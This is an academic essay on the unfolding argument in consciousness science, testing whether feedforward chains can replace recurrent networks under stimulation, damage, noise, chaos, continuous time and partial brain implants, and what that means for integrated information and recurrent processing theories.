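A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory. Earlier work had shown that recurrent networks whose fixed weights are fractions can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can. Cabessa and Siegelmann proved that if the weights may also switch between two values, such as 0 and 1, the networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can. This result might seem to rule out replacing a plastic network with a fixed one.

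The extra power comes from the schedule on which the weights switch. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, one weight could equal 1 at step n if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No Turing machine can produce this list for every n, but the network only has to read the answer from its own weight. Cabessa and Siegelmann state that their networks exceed Turing machines only when no Turing machine can compute the pattern of weight changes. In their model, the weights depend on the time and not on what the network has received or done, and they leave activity-based rules to later work. The one-weight learner, by contrast, uses arithmetic that anyone can do on paper.

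They suggest that an unconstrained environment or quantum randomness might still produce such patterns in nature. But an environment can affect a brain only by acting on it, and a replacement can receive the same inputs. Randomness inside the brain is a separate problem, because the replacement would have to match its probabilities.

Over a finite time, the extra power makes no difference to unfolding. The first million entries of any timetable form a finite list, even if no program could have worked them out. A builder with the list could load it into a row of a million units that delivers one entry per step to every copy. Weights with infinitely many digits don't prevent unfolding either. Cabessa and Siegelmann proved that, up to any chosen step, a network with weights cut to finitely many digits gives the same outputs one step later. The number of digits it needs grows in proportion to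 the number of steps.

They also found that noise removes the advantage. With even slight continuous noise in its units, a plastic network can do no more than a machine with a finite number of states. With common kinds of noise that can produce large disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, it can reliably classify a sequence only by its last r symbols, for some fixed r. A feedforward network that covers the last r symbols can do the same indefinitely. The theorem concerns yes-or-no classifications and does not guarantee that r is small, but it hardly supports the idea that plasticity gives noisy brains an ability that feedforward networks must lack.

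### Stimulating one copy or all of them

Usher and colleagues object that the unfolding argument compares systems at too coarse a level. An experimenter can look for finer differences by interfering with a system while it runs. Electrodes can excite a small group of neurons, and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can disturb a patch of cortex through the skull.

Doerig and colleagues treat such stimulation as additional input. In the chain of copies, a pulse that alters certain neurons in the original must therefore alter the corresponding neurons in every copy at the same step. The pulse then disturbs the state held by each copy in the same way, so the last copy continues to match the original up to the horizon. A pulse that reaches only one copy has a different effect.

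The next table shows this for the odd-even unit and a chain of four copies. The inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, and a pulse reverses the state right after step 2.

| Step | Input | No pulse | Original with pulse | Pulse to last copy only | Pulse to every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original never recovers by itself, because each new state depends on the disturbed one. When the pulse reaches only the last copy, the output is wrong for a single step, because the last copy then receives an undisturbed state from the copy before it. A pulse to the first copy would also affect the output for one step, but three steps later.

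*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* explains the structural reason for this with a 2026 toy model, which compares a device that repeatedly overwrites two registers with an unfolded device that computes each value once and never overwrites it. Disturbing a register can affect everything it later holds, while a disturbance in the unfolded device affects only downstream results. The paper describes the two devices as different in mechanism but equivalent at their boundary, meaning that no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

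The disturbance can also fade in a recurrent network. The running average described earlier multiplies any difference in its state by 0.9 at each step, so a pulse that shifted the state by 0.5 would leave a difference of less than 0.01 after 38 steps. The effect of the corresponding pulse to the last copy of a chain would still disappear after one step. An experimenter could therefore tell the two networks apart by measuring the output promptly, but might not be able to after a few seconds.

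A physical replacement would have trouble passing even the fairer test, in which every copy receives the pulse. A magnetic coil covering a few centimetres of scalp would reach only a small part of a chain 75 centimetres across. The builder would have to install sensors that detect the pulse and relay its effects to all the copies, and do the same for the auditory implant in Doerig and colleagues' example. Drugs, cooling and a blow to the head would each need separate arrangements. The match therefore holds only for a stated set of interventions, just as it holds only for a stated time.

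### Damage and repair

Adam Safron argues in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* that an unfolded system would diverge from the original if someone intervened on it, and that it could not repair its own structure. The result of the pulse to a single copy supports his claim about divergence. The effects of lasting damage vary more, and the chain sometimes does better than the original.

Suppose one part of the odd-even system fails and stays off. If it is the original unit, the system immediately becomes useless. If it is the second copy in a chain of four, the later copies still work, but they calculate as though the unit had been off two steps ago, so the horizon falls from four steps to two. If it is the last copy, the output stays off and the chain is as useless as the damaged original.

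Larger recurrent networks can adjust to the loss of some of their parts. In a simulation described in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, a group of neurons that responded to similar visual angles suddenly died. The surviving neurons immediately responded more strongly and to a wider range of angles because the dead neurons no longer inhibited them. This partly covered the gap before any connection had changed. Plasticity could then add slower adjustments.

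A chain can reproduce this sequence if the corresponding neurons die in every copy. The surviving neurons in each copy lose the same inhibition as those in the original, and the copies pass along any changes in synaptic strength. From the outside, the chain appears to recover exactly as the original does.

Safron's claim is more convincing when only one copy is damaged. A recurrent network can adjust its connections around the gap and keep the adjusted values. In the chain, the damaged copy sends any adjusted values forward and receives its next state from an undamaged neighbour. That state doesn't reflect the damage, so the copy has to start adjusting again at every step. Later copies could detect that something was wrong, but they couldn't send a correction back without creating a loop.

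A builder could make the chain tolerate faults without loops. Three parallel chains could each calculate the output, and a final unit could output the majority answer. A fault in any single chain would then have no effect on behaviour, but the system would be three times the size and would still fail if the final unit were damaged. Outside equipment could also replace every unit at fixed intervals. If the equipment first checked whether a unit was faulty, it would receive a signal from that unit and act back on it, so the combined system would contain a loop. Safron is therefore right that a loop-free system cannot repair itself in response to its own damage.

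### Whether the third premise excludes these tests

Under premise 3, experiments cannot distinguish systems with identical input-output functions unless they measure the systems' inner workings. An experimenter who stimulates a single copy and then counts button presses interferes with the inner workings but measures only behaviour, so this exception does not clearly apply.

But the premise doesn't exclude the experiment either. If stimulation counts as input, stimulating copy 4 is an input the original can't receive, because it has no copy 4. The two systems then compute the same function only over the inputs they share, and premise 3 doesn't apply to the others. Behaviour after a pulse can reveal that only one system has loops, provided the experimenter knows enough about their construction to choose where to place the electrode.

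This knowledge does not settle which system is conscious. Suppose a pulse to a volunteer's visual cortex makes the volunteer report a flash. If every copy in a chain receives the corresponding pulse, the chain reports a flash too. If only the last copy receives it, for one millisecond, the disturbance may vanish before it can produce a report. A defender of causal structure theories can say that the lasting effect in the volunteer's brain made the flash conscious. Doerig and colleagues can answer that the chain received a weaker stimulus, which is equally consistent with the reports.

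*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* suggests that the unfolding argument "loses its grip" once a theory makes predictions about mechanisms as well as boundary behaviour. That is correct if the aim is to identify the mechanism. But to use the result as evidence about experience, a researcher needs some reason to think this mechanism matters, and under premise 4, brain activity cannot serve as that reason from the outset.

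Clinicians already use a test that combines stimulation with internal measurement. The Perturbational Complexity Index, described in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, scores the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. O'Reilly-Shah explains in *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be* that the recording covers roughly 300 milliseconds, and that conscious brains give complex, varied responses while unconscious ones give simple responses or none. He thinks the index measures what a brain does over time, while proponents of integrated information theory think it probes causal structure.

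The index depends only loosely on whether a network has loops, as a chain of 300 whole-brain copies with one-millisecond steps shows. If every copy received the pulse and electrodes recorded only from the last one, the response up to the horizon would match the original's, and so would the score. If only the last copy received the pulse, the response would end after a millisecond and the score would be very low. If only the first copy received it and electrodes covered the whole chain, the disturbance would pass from copy to copy for 300 milliseconds, developing at each step as it would in a brain. The recording would then show a long, complex response, even though the system's Φ is zero.

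## Continuous time, noise and physical devices

The chain of copies gives each step of a network its own copy, but a brain doesn't change in steps. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, and neuroscientists usually describe it with differential equations, which state how fast each quantity is changing at every moment. There are no steps to unfold in this description, because any two moments have others between them and so no state comes just before another, as it does in a stepwise network.

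### Cutting time into steps

A builder can create steps by treating the rate of change as constant for a short time. The simplest model of a membrane is a leaky unit, whose value v decays towards zero:

dv/dt = −v/τ.

Suppose the time constant τ is 10 milliseconds and v starts at 1. After t milliseconds, v is exactly e^(−t/10), which is 0.3679 when t is 10. With steps of 1 millisecond, v loses a tenth of its value at each step and is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.3487, after ten steps. The table shows the results for shorter steps. Its last column gives the time when v drops below 0.5, which might trigger a button press.

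| Step | Copies for 10 ms | Value after 10 ms | Error | Drops below 0.5 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 | 7 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 100 | 0.3660 | 0.0018 | 6.9 ms |
| 0.01 ms | 1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.0002 | 6.93 ms |
| Exact | – | 0.3679 | 0 | 6.93 ms |

Using ten times as many copies makes the error about ten times smaller, and no finite number eliminates it. But even the coarsest version presses the button only 0.07 milliseconds late.

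A more accurate update rule needs fewer copies for the same accuracy. If the builder allows for the decay slowing down during each step, the unit keeps 0.905 of its value per millisecond instead of the simple rule's 0.9. Ten such steps give 0.3685, which is closer to the true value than a hundred steps of the simple rule. Keeping a fraction e^(−0.1) would give the exact value at the end of every millisecond, so for an undisturbed unit the error comes from the simple rule, not from dividing time into steps.

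Steps do lose information when input arrives partway through a step. Suppose a pulse raises the unit's value by 1. If it arrives 0.1 milliseconds into a step, 0.914 of its effect remains at the end of that step, but if it arrives at 0.9 milliseconds, 0.990 remains. A chain that receives only the number of pulses in each millisecond cannot distinguish these cases, and shorter steps reduce the resulting error but do not eliminate it.

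A builder can also remove loops without cutting time at all. Take a leaky unit that feeds its output back to itself at just the strength that cancels the leak, so that it holds a value indefinitely. To unfold it, put ordinary leaky units in a row and let each receive the output of the unit before it in place of its own. If a pulse sets all of them to 1 and the first unit receives nothing afterwards, the k-th unit has the value

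e^(−t/τ) × [1 + t/τ + (t/τ)²/2! + … + (t/τ)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

As k grows, the bracket approaches e^(t/τ), so the value approaches 1. After 100 milliseconds, with τ at 10 milliseconds, the tenth unit has fallen to 0.46, the twentieth is at 0.997, and the thirtieth is within a millionth of 1. The method extends to larger networks. If L is a limit on how strongly the units affect one another's rates of change, the error after time t is at most a constant times (Lt)^k/k!. This bound approaches zero as k grows, because k! eventually outgrows (Lt)^k. However, each unit in the row still leaks, so its present value affects its future value.

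### Chaos and the number of digits

Errors in a single leaky unit fade, as they do in a running average. But in a chaotic system, a small difference grows on average as e^(λt), where λ is the rate of divergence, until it is as large as the system allows.

A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Each step doubles the number and drops anything before the point, which moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. If the output is always the first digit after the point, a copy that stores 20 digits of the starting number gives 20 correct outputs before it runs out of digits, and each further output needs one more stored digit.

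The same relation holds generally. If the copy starts with an error δ and must end with an error no larger than ε, then δe^(λT) must not exceed ε. The number of binary digits, or bits, that the copy needs is therefore

log₂(1/δ) = log₂(1/ε) + λT/ln 2.

The first term is the accuracy required at the end. The second is the extra precision required because of chaos, which is large but finite and grows in proportion to the duration. If λ were 10 per second, it would be 14.4 bits for one second, 866 for a minute and about 52,000 for an hour. The number of copies also grows in proportion to the duration, so the size of the whole chain grows at least with the square of the duration.

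The simple stepping rule would need far more steps. Its error falls only in proportion to the step length, and a minute of divergence at this rate magnifies errors by e⁶⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, so the steps would have to be shorter by roughly that factor. More elaborate rules, like the one that used 0.905, avoid this problem. If the equations are smooth enough, the builder can keep the step length fixed and add more terms to each step, and the number of terms grows only in proportion to the duration.

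It is also uncertain how chaotic a working brain can be. *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits* (Maass, Joshi and Sontag, 2007) discusses model circuits with synapses so strong that activity doesn't die away. Such circuits tend to retain the past, but minor details of starting conditions and inputs from long ago dominate what they retain. The paper concludes that this chaotic regime is apparently unsuitable for combining new input with selected parts of the past, which brains do all the time.

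### A brain that would not repeat itself

Suppose random disturbances in a brain start at a thousandth of the range of its activity and grow exponentially at a rate of 10 per second. They would fill the whole range in about 0.7 seconds. If someone returned the brain to an earlier state and gave it the same inputs, it would soon do something different, so it would be unfair to require a replacement to reproduce one particular run.

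For noisy systems, "the same behaviour" has to mean the same probabilities. Two systems are equivalent up to time T if, for every sequence of inputs up to T, they give the same probability to every set of output sequences. They are approximately equivalent if these probabilities differ by at most ε. An experimenter who runs one session and guesses which system it was will then be right with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2. If ε is 0.001, that is 50.05 per cent. After 100 sessions, each with a fresh start, the probability is still at most 55 per cent.

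The definition refers to whole sequences because matching the probabilities at each moment is not enough. In binocular rivalry, suppose that noise decides at the first step whether a viewer sees the house or the face, and that the choice then lasts for a second. In a chain of copies where each copy has its own noise, different copies make different choices. The last copy's output at successive steps comes from calculations that began in different copies, so its report would flicker at random between house and face. The chance of "house" at each moment would be one half, as in the viewer, but the sequence would not match the viewer's. Feeding the same random disturbance to corresponding units in every copy at the same step fixes this. It adds no loop, because the noise source sends signals to the copies and receives none.

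The theorem by He and colleagues about noisy networks shows that the output probabilities match at one chosen horizon. An experiment that records a series of responses over time needs a stronger match, across the whole series, and this requires shared noise.

Noise makes the precision problem much easier. Suppose the noise at each step follows a bell curve with spread σ, and the copy's rule is wrong by at most η. The error shifts the bell curve slightly, which changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 0.4η/σ. Over N steps the total change is at most 0.4Nη/σ. The errors add up instead of multiplying, even in a chaotic system, because the original was almost as likely to reach a state that is off by much less than σ.

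Over one minute at one step per millisecond, with σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, a single noisy quantity needs about 31 bits. Without noise, the same quantity would need 866 bits because of chaos. If 86 billion units each have independent noise of this kind, each unit needs about 50 bits for one minute and about 75 bits for eighty years. If noise reaches every unit, as this calculation assumes, a noisy chaotic brain is easier to match than a noiseless chaotic one.

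The limits that noise places on plastic networks also apply more widely. Maass and Orponen proved them for analog devices that compute in discrete steps, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag (1998) found that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot recognise whether arbitrarily long sequences began with a 0. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping the stored answer, that answer is right only 57 per cent of the time after a million steps. Maass and Sontag also describe how to build feedforward networks that withstand this kind of noise.

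In 2007, Maass, Joshi and Sontag published a more optimistic result about memory. They proved that a noisy system with feedback can reliably keep track of the state of any finite-state machine, except for short periods after the state changes. The two results are compatible if they differ in the size of the disturbances they allow. A latch can withstand disturbances below a certain size indefinitely, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it will eventually produce a disturbance large enough to flip the latch.

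Defenders of integrated information theory have a particular reason not to argue that noise in the brain rules out an exact copy. According to the theory, unreliable units weaken a system's power over its own states, so a more random brain would probably be less conscious. Albantakis and colleagues write that substrates with too much indeterminism cannot grow into large conscious wholes, and they describe neurons as nearly deterministic when background conditions are well controlled.

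### Two theorems in continuous time

Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, studied systems of n quantities that change according to dx/dt = F(x), where F is smooth. They proved that for any finite time T and margin of error, some continuous-time recurrent network, if it starts in an appropriate state, has n output units that stay within that margin of the n quantities from time 0 to T. The same network works for every starting point of the system in a closed and bounded region. Neither the system nor the network receives input, but later work extended the result to systems that do.

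Their proof first approximates F with a feedforward network, then feeds that network's output back so that it drives its own changes. If the approximate rule is off by at most ε₁, and L limits how sharply F varies from one state to another, the error at time T is at most

(ε₁/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

If L is 10 per second, keeping this bound at 0.01 for one second requires ε₁ to be no more than about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. For two seconds, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. As in Schäfer and Zimmermann's theorem for discrete steps, T has to be fixed before the network is chosen. The proof also relies on choosing a time constant for the units that is long enough for the leak to hardly matter, and a real membrane's time constant couldn't be chosen freely.

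This theorem cannot support premise 2 of the unfolding argument, because the imitating network is recurrent. A 2025 result by Bishop removes the time limit, showing that recurrent networks can follow the paths of random systems with random inputs to any desired accuracy, uniformly over an unlimited time. It cannot support the premise either, for the same reason.

Feedforward networks are the subject of a different theorem, which Maass and Sontag (2000) proved in *Neural Systems as Nonlinear Filters*. A filter, in their sense, turns one function of time into another, as an ear turns a changing sound pressure into a changing nerve signal. It is time-invariant if delaying the input simply delays the output by the same amount. Maass and Sontag considered networks whose wiring runs one way but whose synapses change strength from moment to moment, as biological synapses do, sometimes by several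 hundred per cent. In their basic model, a synapse with input x has the strength

w(t) = W × [1 + ρ ∫₀^∞ x(t−s) e^(−s/γ) ds],

where W is its resting strength, ρ sets how much recent input boosts it, and γ is how long the boost lasts. If γ is 100 milliseconds, a second flash that follows the first by 50 milliseconds finds 61 per cent of the boost still there. After half a second, less than 1 per cent remains. The response to the second flash therefore depends on the interval between the two, without any row of nodes to store the first.

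Maass and Sontag proved that, for bounded inputs that meet some further conditions, such networks can approximate a filter to any accuracy if and only if it is time-invariant and has fading memory. One hidden layer is enough. Because the filter is time-invariant, an approximation that is good at one moment for all permitted inputs is good at every moment, however long the input lasts. The theorem still holds when synapses weaken with use as well as strengthen.

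Of the results discussed here, this one gives premise 2 its best support in continuous time, but it concerns approximations and a limited class of behaviour. It describes the average activity of pools of neurons, so it ignores randomness in individual cells. It also excludes lasting memories, such as Maass and Sontag's example of a latch that switches on when its input reaches 1 and stays on. A recurrent circuit that excites itself can do this without noise.

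Maass and colleagues reported in 2007 that earlier models of cortical circuits, in which the trained output neurons sent no feedback to the circuit, could combine information over only 200 to 300 milliseconds. That was too short for working memory, for accumulating evidence before a decision, or for holding the eyes in a chosen position. The models managed such tasks once they had feedback from trained neurons, so even in continuous time, loops mainly add lasting memory. Maass and colleagues also proved that certain fixed systems, given the right feedback and readout, can respond to input exactly as any differential equation of a given order would.

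### Whether any device is strictly feedforward

The wiring of Maass and Sontag's networks is feedforward, but each synapse carries a decaying trace of past input. The trace at one moment helps determine the trace at the next, as with the voltage of a leaky unit. This dependence is a loop under the definition that makes the odd-even unit recurrent. Maass and Sontag note that a feedforward network could have lasting memory if any of its neurons or synapses had permanent memory.

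Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that simulating even a feedforward network of biological neurons involves recurrence. The simulation divides time into steps and calculates each neuron's next state from its current one. The diagram of the calculation therefore has a loop from each neuron back to itself, although the network's wiring has no loops. Electronic hardware has the same dependence on earlier states, because every real wire and transistor stores some charge, which makes its voltage depend on its earlier voltage.

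Real components also act back on what drives them. Suppose a source charges one capacitor through a resistor, and that capacitor charges a second, identical one through an equal resistor. With V for voltage, R for resistance and C for capacitance, the first capacitor follows

dV₁/dt = (V_source − V₁)/RC + (V₂ − V₁)/RC.

The second term contains V₂, the voltage downstream. If the second capacitor starts out charged, current flows backwards and raises the voltage of the first. A real amplifier between the two can reduce this effect to a tiny fraction of its size, but can't eliminate it.

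If all of this counts as recurrence, no physical device is strictly feedforward, and premise 2 is false as a claim about things that could exist. But so broad a definition would create a problem for the theories the argument targets. Lamme counts the first sweep of visual activity as feedforward, although it passes through neurons with leaky membranes, so his sense of "feedforward" must allow leaks. A chain of copies built from the same neurons is also feedforward in that sense, so the objection does not defend his theory.

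Integrated information theory is more demanding, because it gives a feedforward system a score of exactly zero. It handles a unit's influence on itself by counting that unit separately. Albantakis and colleagues compare three versions of the eight-coin tollbooth. The first has a Φ of 21.01, in the theory's units of information. The second has a Φ of only 3.64, although cutting it in two does just as much damage. The third, like Hanson and Walker's counter, has no integrated information as a whole and breaks up into three separate complexes with very small values. By the same reasoning, a chain of leaky units with strictly one-way connections would have many minimal experiences, none of them belonging to the whole. This is enough to raise the dilemma, since the theory attributes a single rich experience to the person whose behaviour the chain copies.

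Influence that returns from later units to earlier ones is a bigger problem, because the whole chain may then score slightly above zero. But a positive score is not enough to make a system conscious in this theory, because only the most integrated set of units among those that overlap counts. In another of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network of six units scores 0.15 while four of its units score 0.27 on their own, so only the four form a complex. In a further example, three pairs of units with weak links between the pairs form three separate complexes. A chain of copies joined by faint return currents might break up in the same way.

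Nobody has calculated this for a realistic chain, and an exact calculation is impractical for systems of more than about a dozen elements. But the unfolding argument only requires two systems that behave alike and that the theory treats very differently, so the chain's score doesn't have to be exactly zero. A defender of the theory could answer the argument by claiming that the faint return currents are enough to give the chain a rich experience like the original's. Consciousness would then depend on amplifier leakage too weak to affect behaviour, and the theory would be no easier to test.

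### The grain of integrated information theory

The appeal to continuous time creates a further difficulty for integrated information theory, because Φ is not defined for a continuous brain. Albantakis and colleagues assume that a system updates in discrete steps and has a finite number of states. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi list this as an unresolved problem and write that applying the theory to a brain would require making its variables discrete or extending the mathematics to continuous ones. Nine years later, Albantakis and colleagues still listed a possible conflict between discrete, finite units and current physics among the ways the theory might be wrong.

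The length of the time steps can change whether a system counts as integrated. Suppose two units copy each other once per millisecond. At that timescale each depends on the other, so the pair is integrated. But every 2 milliseconds each unit returns to its own earlier value, so sampling the pair at that interval shows two separate units, each of which influences only itself.

Very short steps cause a different problem. In the leaky unit, the fraction of the value that carries over from one step to the next is 0.9 for a 1-millisecond step, 0.99 for 0.1 milliseconds and 0.999 for 0.01 milliseconds. As the steps shrink, each unit's next value depends more on its own present value and less on other units, so the integration measured in one step should also shrink. With 100-millisecond steps, almost none of the present value carries over.

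The theory addresses this by using the grain, meaning the size of the units and the length of the steps, at which integrated information is greatest. This gives a brain a definite Φ, provided that such a maximum exists, but coarse units can create loops that are absent at a finer grain. In a chain of three copies, the first influences the second and the second influences the third. If the first and third copies are grouped into one large unit, that unit influences the second copy and is influenced by it. The coarse description therefore has a loop, even though no influence returns to the first copy. To keep the chain's Φ at zero at every grain, the theory needs a rule that excludes such groupings.

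A preferred grain also makes an exact copy less necessary. Suppose that integrated information in a brain peaks at steps of 30 milliseconds. Under the theory, the brain is then a discrete system with a finite number of states, and Albantakis and colleagues say a feedforward architecture can imitate such a system. Ten copies, one per step, would match this coarse model for 300 milliseconds.

The defender can fairly object that the coarse model leaves out behaviour a laboratory can measure, such as whether a button press came at 410 or 415 milliseconds. The builder then has to use finer steps, and with steps of 0.1 milliseconds the same 300 milliseconds require 3,000 copies. Some discrepancy will always remain, and a sensitive enough instrument might detect it. But according to the theory, the experience depends on what happens at the 30-millisecond grain, so a discrepancy of a few microseconds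 in a button press would be no evidence that only one of the systems is conscious.

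## Whether the argument needs a replacement that could be built

Limits of time, size, speed and precision leave some feedforward replacements easy to make and others impossible. How much this matters depends on what "exist" means in premise 2, which holds that for any recurrent system there exist feedforward systems with the same input-output function. The word has at least four possible senses. It could mean that mathematicians can define such a system, that the laws of physics permit one, that some present or future technology can build one, or that experimenters can use one now.

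### Four senses of "exist"

According to the unfolding argument, causal structure theories are either false or untestable. The table shows what happens to each alternative in each sense of "exist".

| Sense of "exist" | Example | Does "false" follow? | Does "untestable" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematically definable | A table of replies for every hour-long conversation | Only if the theory identifies consciousness with loops and its defender grants an exception | Only about systems that can never occur |
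| Allowed by physical law | A 5,000-tonne chain that matches a brain for an hour | If the defender grants that the chain could be conscious | Yes, if the theory covers all possible systems |
| Buildable by some technology | An implant that replaces a small brain region | If the patient's reports count as evidence | If they do not |
| Available now | An unfolded game-playing program | No | No |

Doerig and colleagues use more than one of these senses. They present unfolded systems as a matter of mathematics. They concede that nobody has observed an unfolded cortex and that probably nobody ever will, but they do not think this alone is a reason to doubt the argument. They add that the argument does not require unfolding a whole brain, because it also works for the smallest part that is relevant to consciousness under a given theory. They also point to pairs of computer programs that already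 exist.

If a volunteer's feedforward twin could never physically exist, it could never press a button to give a report that contradicts a theory. Its definition matters more to a theory that identifies consciousness with a kind of structure, as integrated information theory does. An identity allows no exceptions, even imaginary ones. If water is H₂O, nothing without hydrogen could have been water. A proponent who granted that a feedforward network would be conscious if it existed would have to give up the identity. But the proponent can refuse to grant this, and the theory then has an untestable consequence about something that cannot occur, as many respectable theories do.

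The second sense makes the argument stronger. Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*, holds that unfolded systems are possible under the present laws of nature. He imagines a machine that randomly either unfolds a person's brain or leaves it alone. Either way, the person comes out with the same beliefs, including the belief that they are conscious, and cannot tell what the machine did. Michel concludes that if integrated information theory is true, people cannot be immediately certain that they are conscious, although the theory takes this certainty as its starting point.

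The chain of copies supports Michel's claim about physical possibility. To wonder about the machine for five minutes, an unfolded person would need 300,000 copies, weighing 420 tonnes. Michel also imagines an unfolded double of Giulio Tononi, who develops the theory and then discovers that it implies he is not conscious. If that took twenty years, the chain would weigh about 880 million tonnes. Nobody will build either chain, but no known law forbids them. A theory stated as a law of nature has to cover them, and no experiment within the argument's premises could check a defender's claim that they are unconscious.

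Suppose instead that physics ruled out every feedforward system that behaves like a person. Then the claim that consciousness requires loops would have no counterexample among systems with human behaviour. But researchers would be no closer to knowing whether loops matter in themselves or merely accompany the abilities that do. Experimenters separate two possible causes by changing one while holding the other fixed, and here they could not remove the loops while keeping the abilities. Support for the theory would have to come from something other than such experiments. Usher and colleagues, who criticise the unfolding argument, think that simplicity and fit with background knowledge can favour a theory even when its statements are not directly verifiable.

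### Replacing part of a brain

A partial replacement, such as the auditory implant that Doerig and colleagues describe, is the most promising way to base the argument on a device that could be built. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the example assumes the sound-processing areas are somewhat isolated from the rest of the brain, and they leave open whether this is true of real brains. If it is not, unfolding still applies to the whole brain, but the replacement would then be a chain weighing thousands of tonnes if it had to last an hour.

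An isolated region can still interact with the rest of the brain. The auditory cortex receives signals from other parts of the cortex as well as from the ears, and the implant can treat all of them as inputs. The surgeon needs a boundary at which the implant can receive and reproduce every influence that matters. Nerve impulses are easier to handle, but neurons also affect their neighbours through diffusing chemicals and weak electric fields, so an implant that handled only impulses might still change the surrounding tissue.

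A less obvious problem is that replacing a region does not remove loops that run partly outside it. Suppose that unit A copies what unit B did one step earlier, and B does the same with A. If both start on, they stay on, and if both start off, they stay off, so together they store one bit indefinitely. A surgeon who replaces A alone needs a device that remembers its input for only one step. The pair will still store the bit, but A's activity will still return to A through B. To remove the loop, the surgeon would have to replace both units, and no feedforward device of fixed size could then store the bit indefinitely.

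An implant in a brain involves the same trade-off. Its horizon has to cover only what the region it replaces retains by itself, because anything the region maintains by exchanging signals with other areas comes back to the implant as input. But this exchange still forms loops between the implant and the other areas. Removing those loops requires replacing the other areas too, and the horizon must then cover everything the replaced areas retained together.

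Other areas can also send the implant's errors back to it. If its output is off by ε and the surrounding loop returns a fraction g of any error, the total error is

ε + gε + g²ε + … = ε/(1−g),

provided that g is less than 1. With ε at 0.01, the error settles at 0.02 if g is 0.5 and at 0.1 if g is 0.9. If g is 1.1, a single error grows more than a hundredfold in fifty rounds. A short horizon is therefore safe if the region's memory fades and the loops around it dampen small disturbances. It may also be safe if the errors are tiny compared with the brain's own noise.

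Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, use a version of the implant to argue against Lamme's recurrent processing theory. They imagine replacing the primary visual cortex with a feedforward equivalent and argue that the patient would report no difference, so recurrent processing there cannot be necessary to explain the data. But Lamme's theory concerns signals that return from higher visual areas. If the surgeon replaced only the primary visual cortex, the higher areas would still send signals to the implant and receive its responses, so a defender could say that recurrent processing was continuing. The implant would therefore also have to replace the higher areas in the relevant loops, and the further those loops extend, the less the surgeon gains by replacing only part of the brain.

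For integrated information theory, the proof that Φ is zero no longer applies, because the brain and the implant together contain many loops. Proponents would have to calculate whether the implant belonged to the brain's main complex, and their account of the cerebellum suggests they would expect that it did not. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, the theory holds that the cerebellum's modular and mainly feedforward anatomy explains why it contributes nothing to experience, despite its many neurons and its connections to the rest of the brain. If this reasoning also applies to the implant, the patient who says "I hear the drizzle of the rain" no longer hears it.

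Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, discuss a similar patient, with a digital chip replacing a part of the brain crucial for consciousness. They argue against the view that only living matter can be conscious even if other matter could process information in the same way, but they make the same point about reports. They note that real cases are getting closer. Researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient and evoked simple visual experiences, which the patient described. However, such a device replaces the eyes and optic nerves, and the cortex it stimulates still has its loops, so this case provides no evidence about whether the loops are necessary.

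*Duplicating the Brain* reports Chirimuuta's objection to a thought experiment in which digital chips replace neurons one at a time. She argues that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate than an electronic substitute. If she is right, an electronic implant could not exactly match even one neuron, and a suitable implant would be harder to build. But unfolding requires only different wiring, so a builder could in principle make the chain from living neurons. Her objection does not show that the implant's behaviour requires loops.

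If surgeons ever built a suitable implant and a patient's reports about sound did not change, causal structure theorists would have to accept the reports as evidence against their theory or find a reason, other than the theory itself, to distrust the patient.

### Programs that play the same games

Doerig and colleagues' real-life examples are two programs that play Atari games. Mnih and colleagues described the feedforward one in 2013, and Hausknecht and Stone described the recurrent one in 2015. Programs with similar scores can play very differently. If a game contains 100 moments at which two moves are equally good, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to earn the same score.

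These programs received different inputs. The feedforward program chose each move from the last four frames it had sampled, which covered roughly a quarter of a second. The recurrent program received one frame at a time and carried its own state forward, so earlier events could still affect its moves. Hausknecht and Stone also found that when programs trained on complete information had to play with some of it missing, the recurrent program's performance fell less, so an experimenter could tell the two apart without looking inside either.

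Unfolding the recurrent program would produce a much better pair. If a game lasts five minutes, with fifteen moves per second, the unfolded chain needs 4,500 copies of the program's recurrent layer. With 512 units in that layer, as in Hausknecht and Stone's design, the total is about 2.3 million units. A builder could put these into dedicated circuits, and the chain would make the same moves as the original until the game ended.

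Even an exact pair of players would not force a causal structure theorist to choose between the dilemma's two horns. Nobody has a reason to treat joystick movements as a sign of experience, so the pair provides no evidence about consciousness that a theory could contradict. The same is true of the two small robots that Doerig and colleagues say one could build by unfolding. The systems that researchers can unfold at present do nothing that would persuade most people they are conscious. Researchers do trust what people report, but human brains are too large to unfold.

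### Testing theories on humans first

Usher and colleagues argue that researchers should build and test theories of consciousness on humans before applying them to very different systems. They reason that a report is good evidence of experience only if the experimenter has no reason to suspect deception, the path from experience to speech is working, and the speaker resembles the experimenter in relevant ways, such as brain structure and information processing. A feedforward robot does not meet the last condition, so its statements do not settle whether it has experiences.

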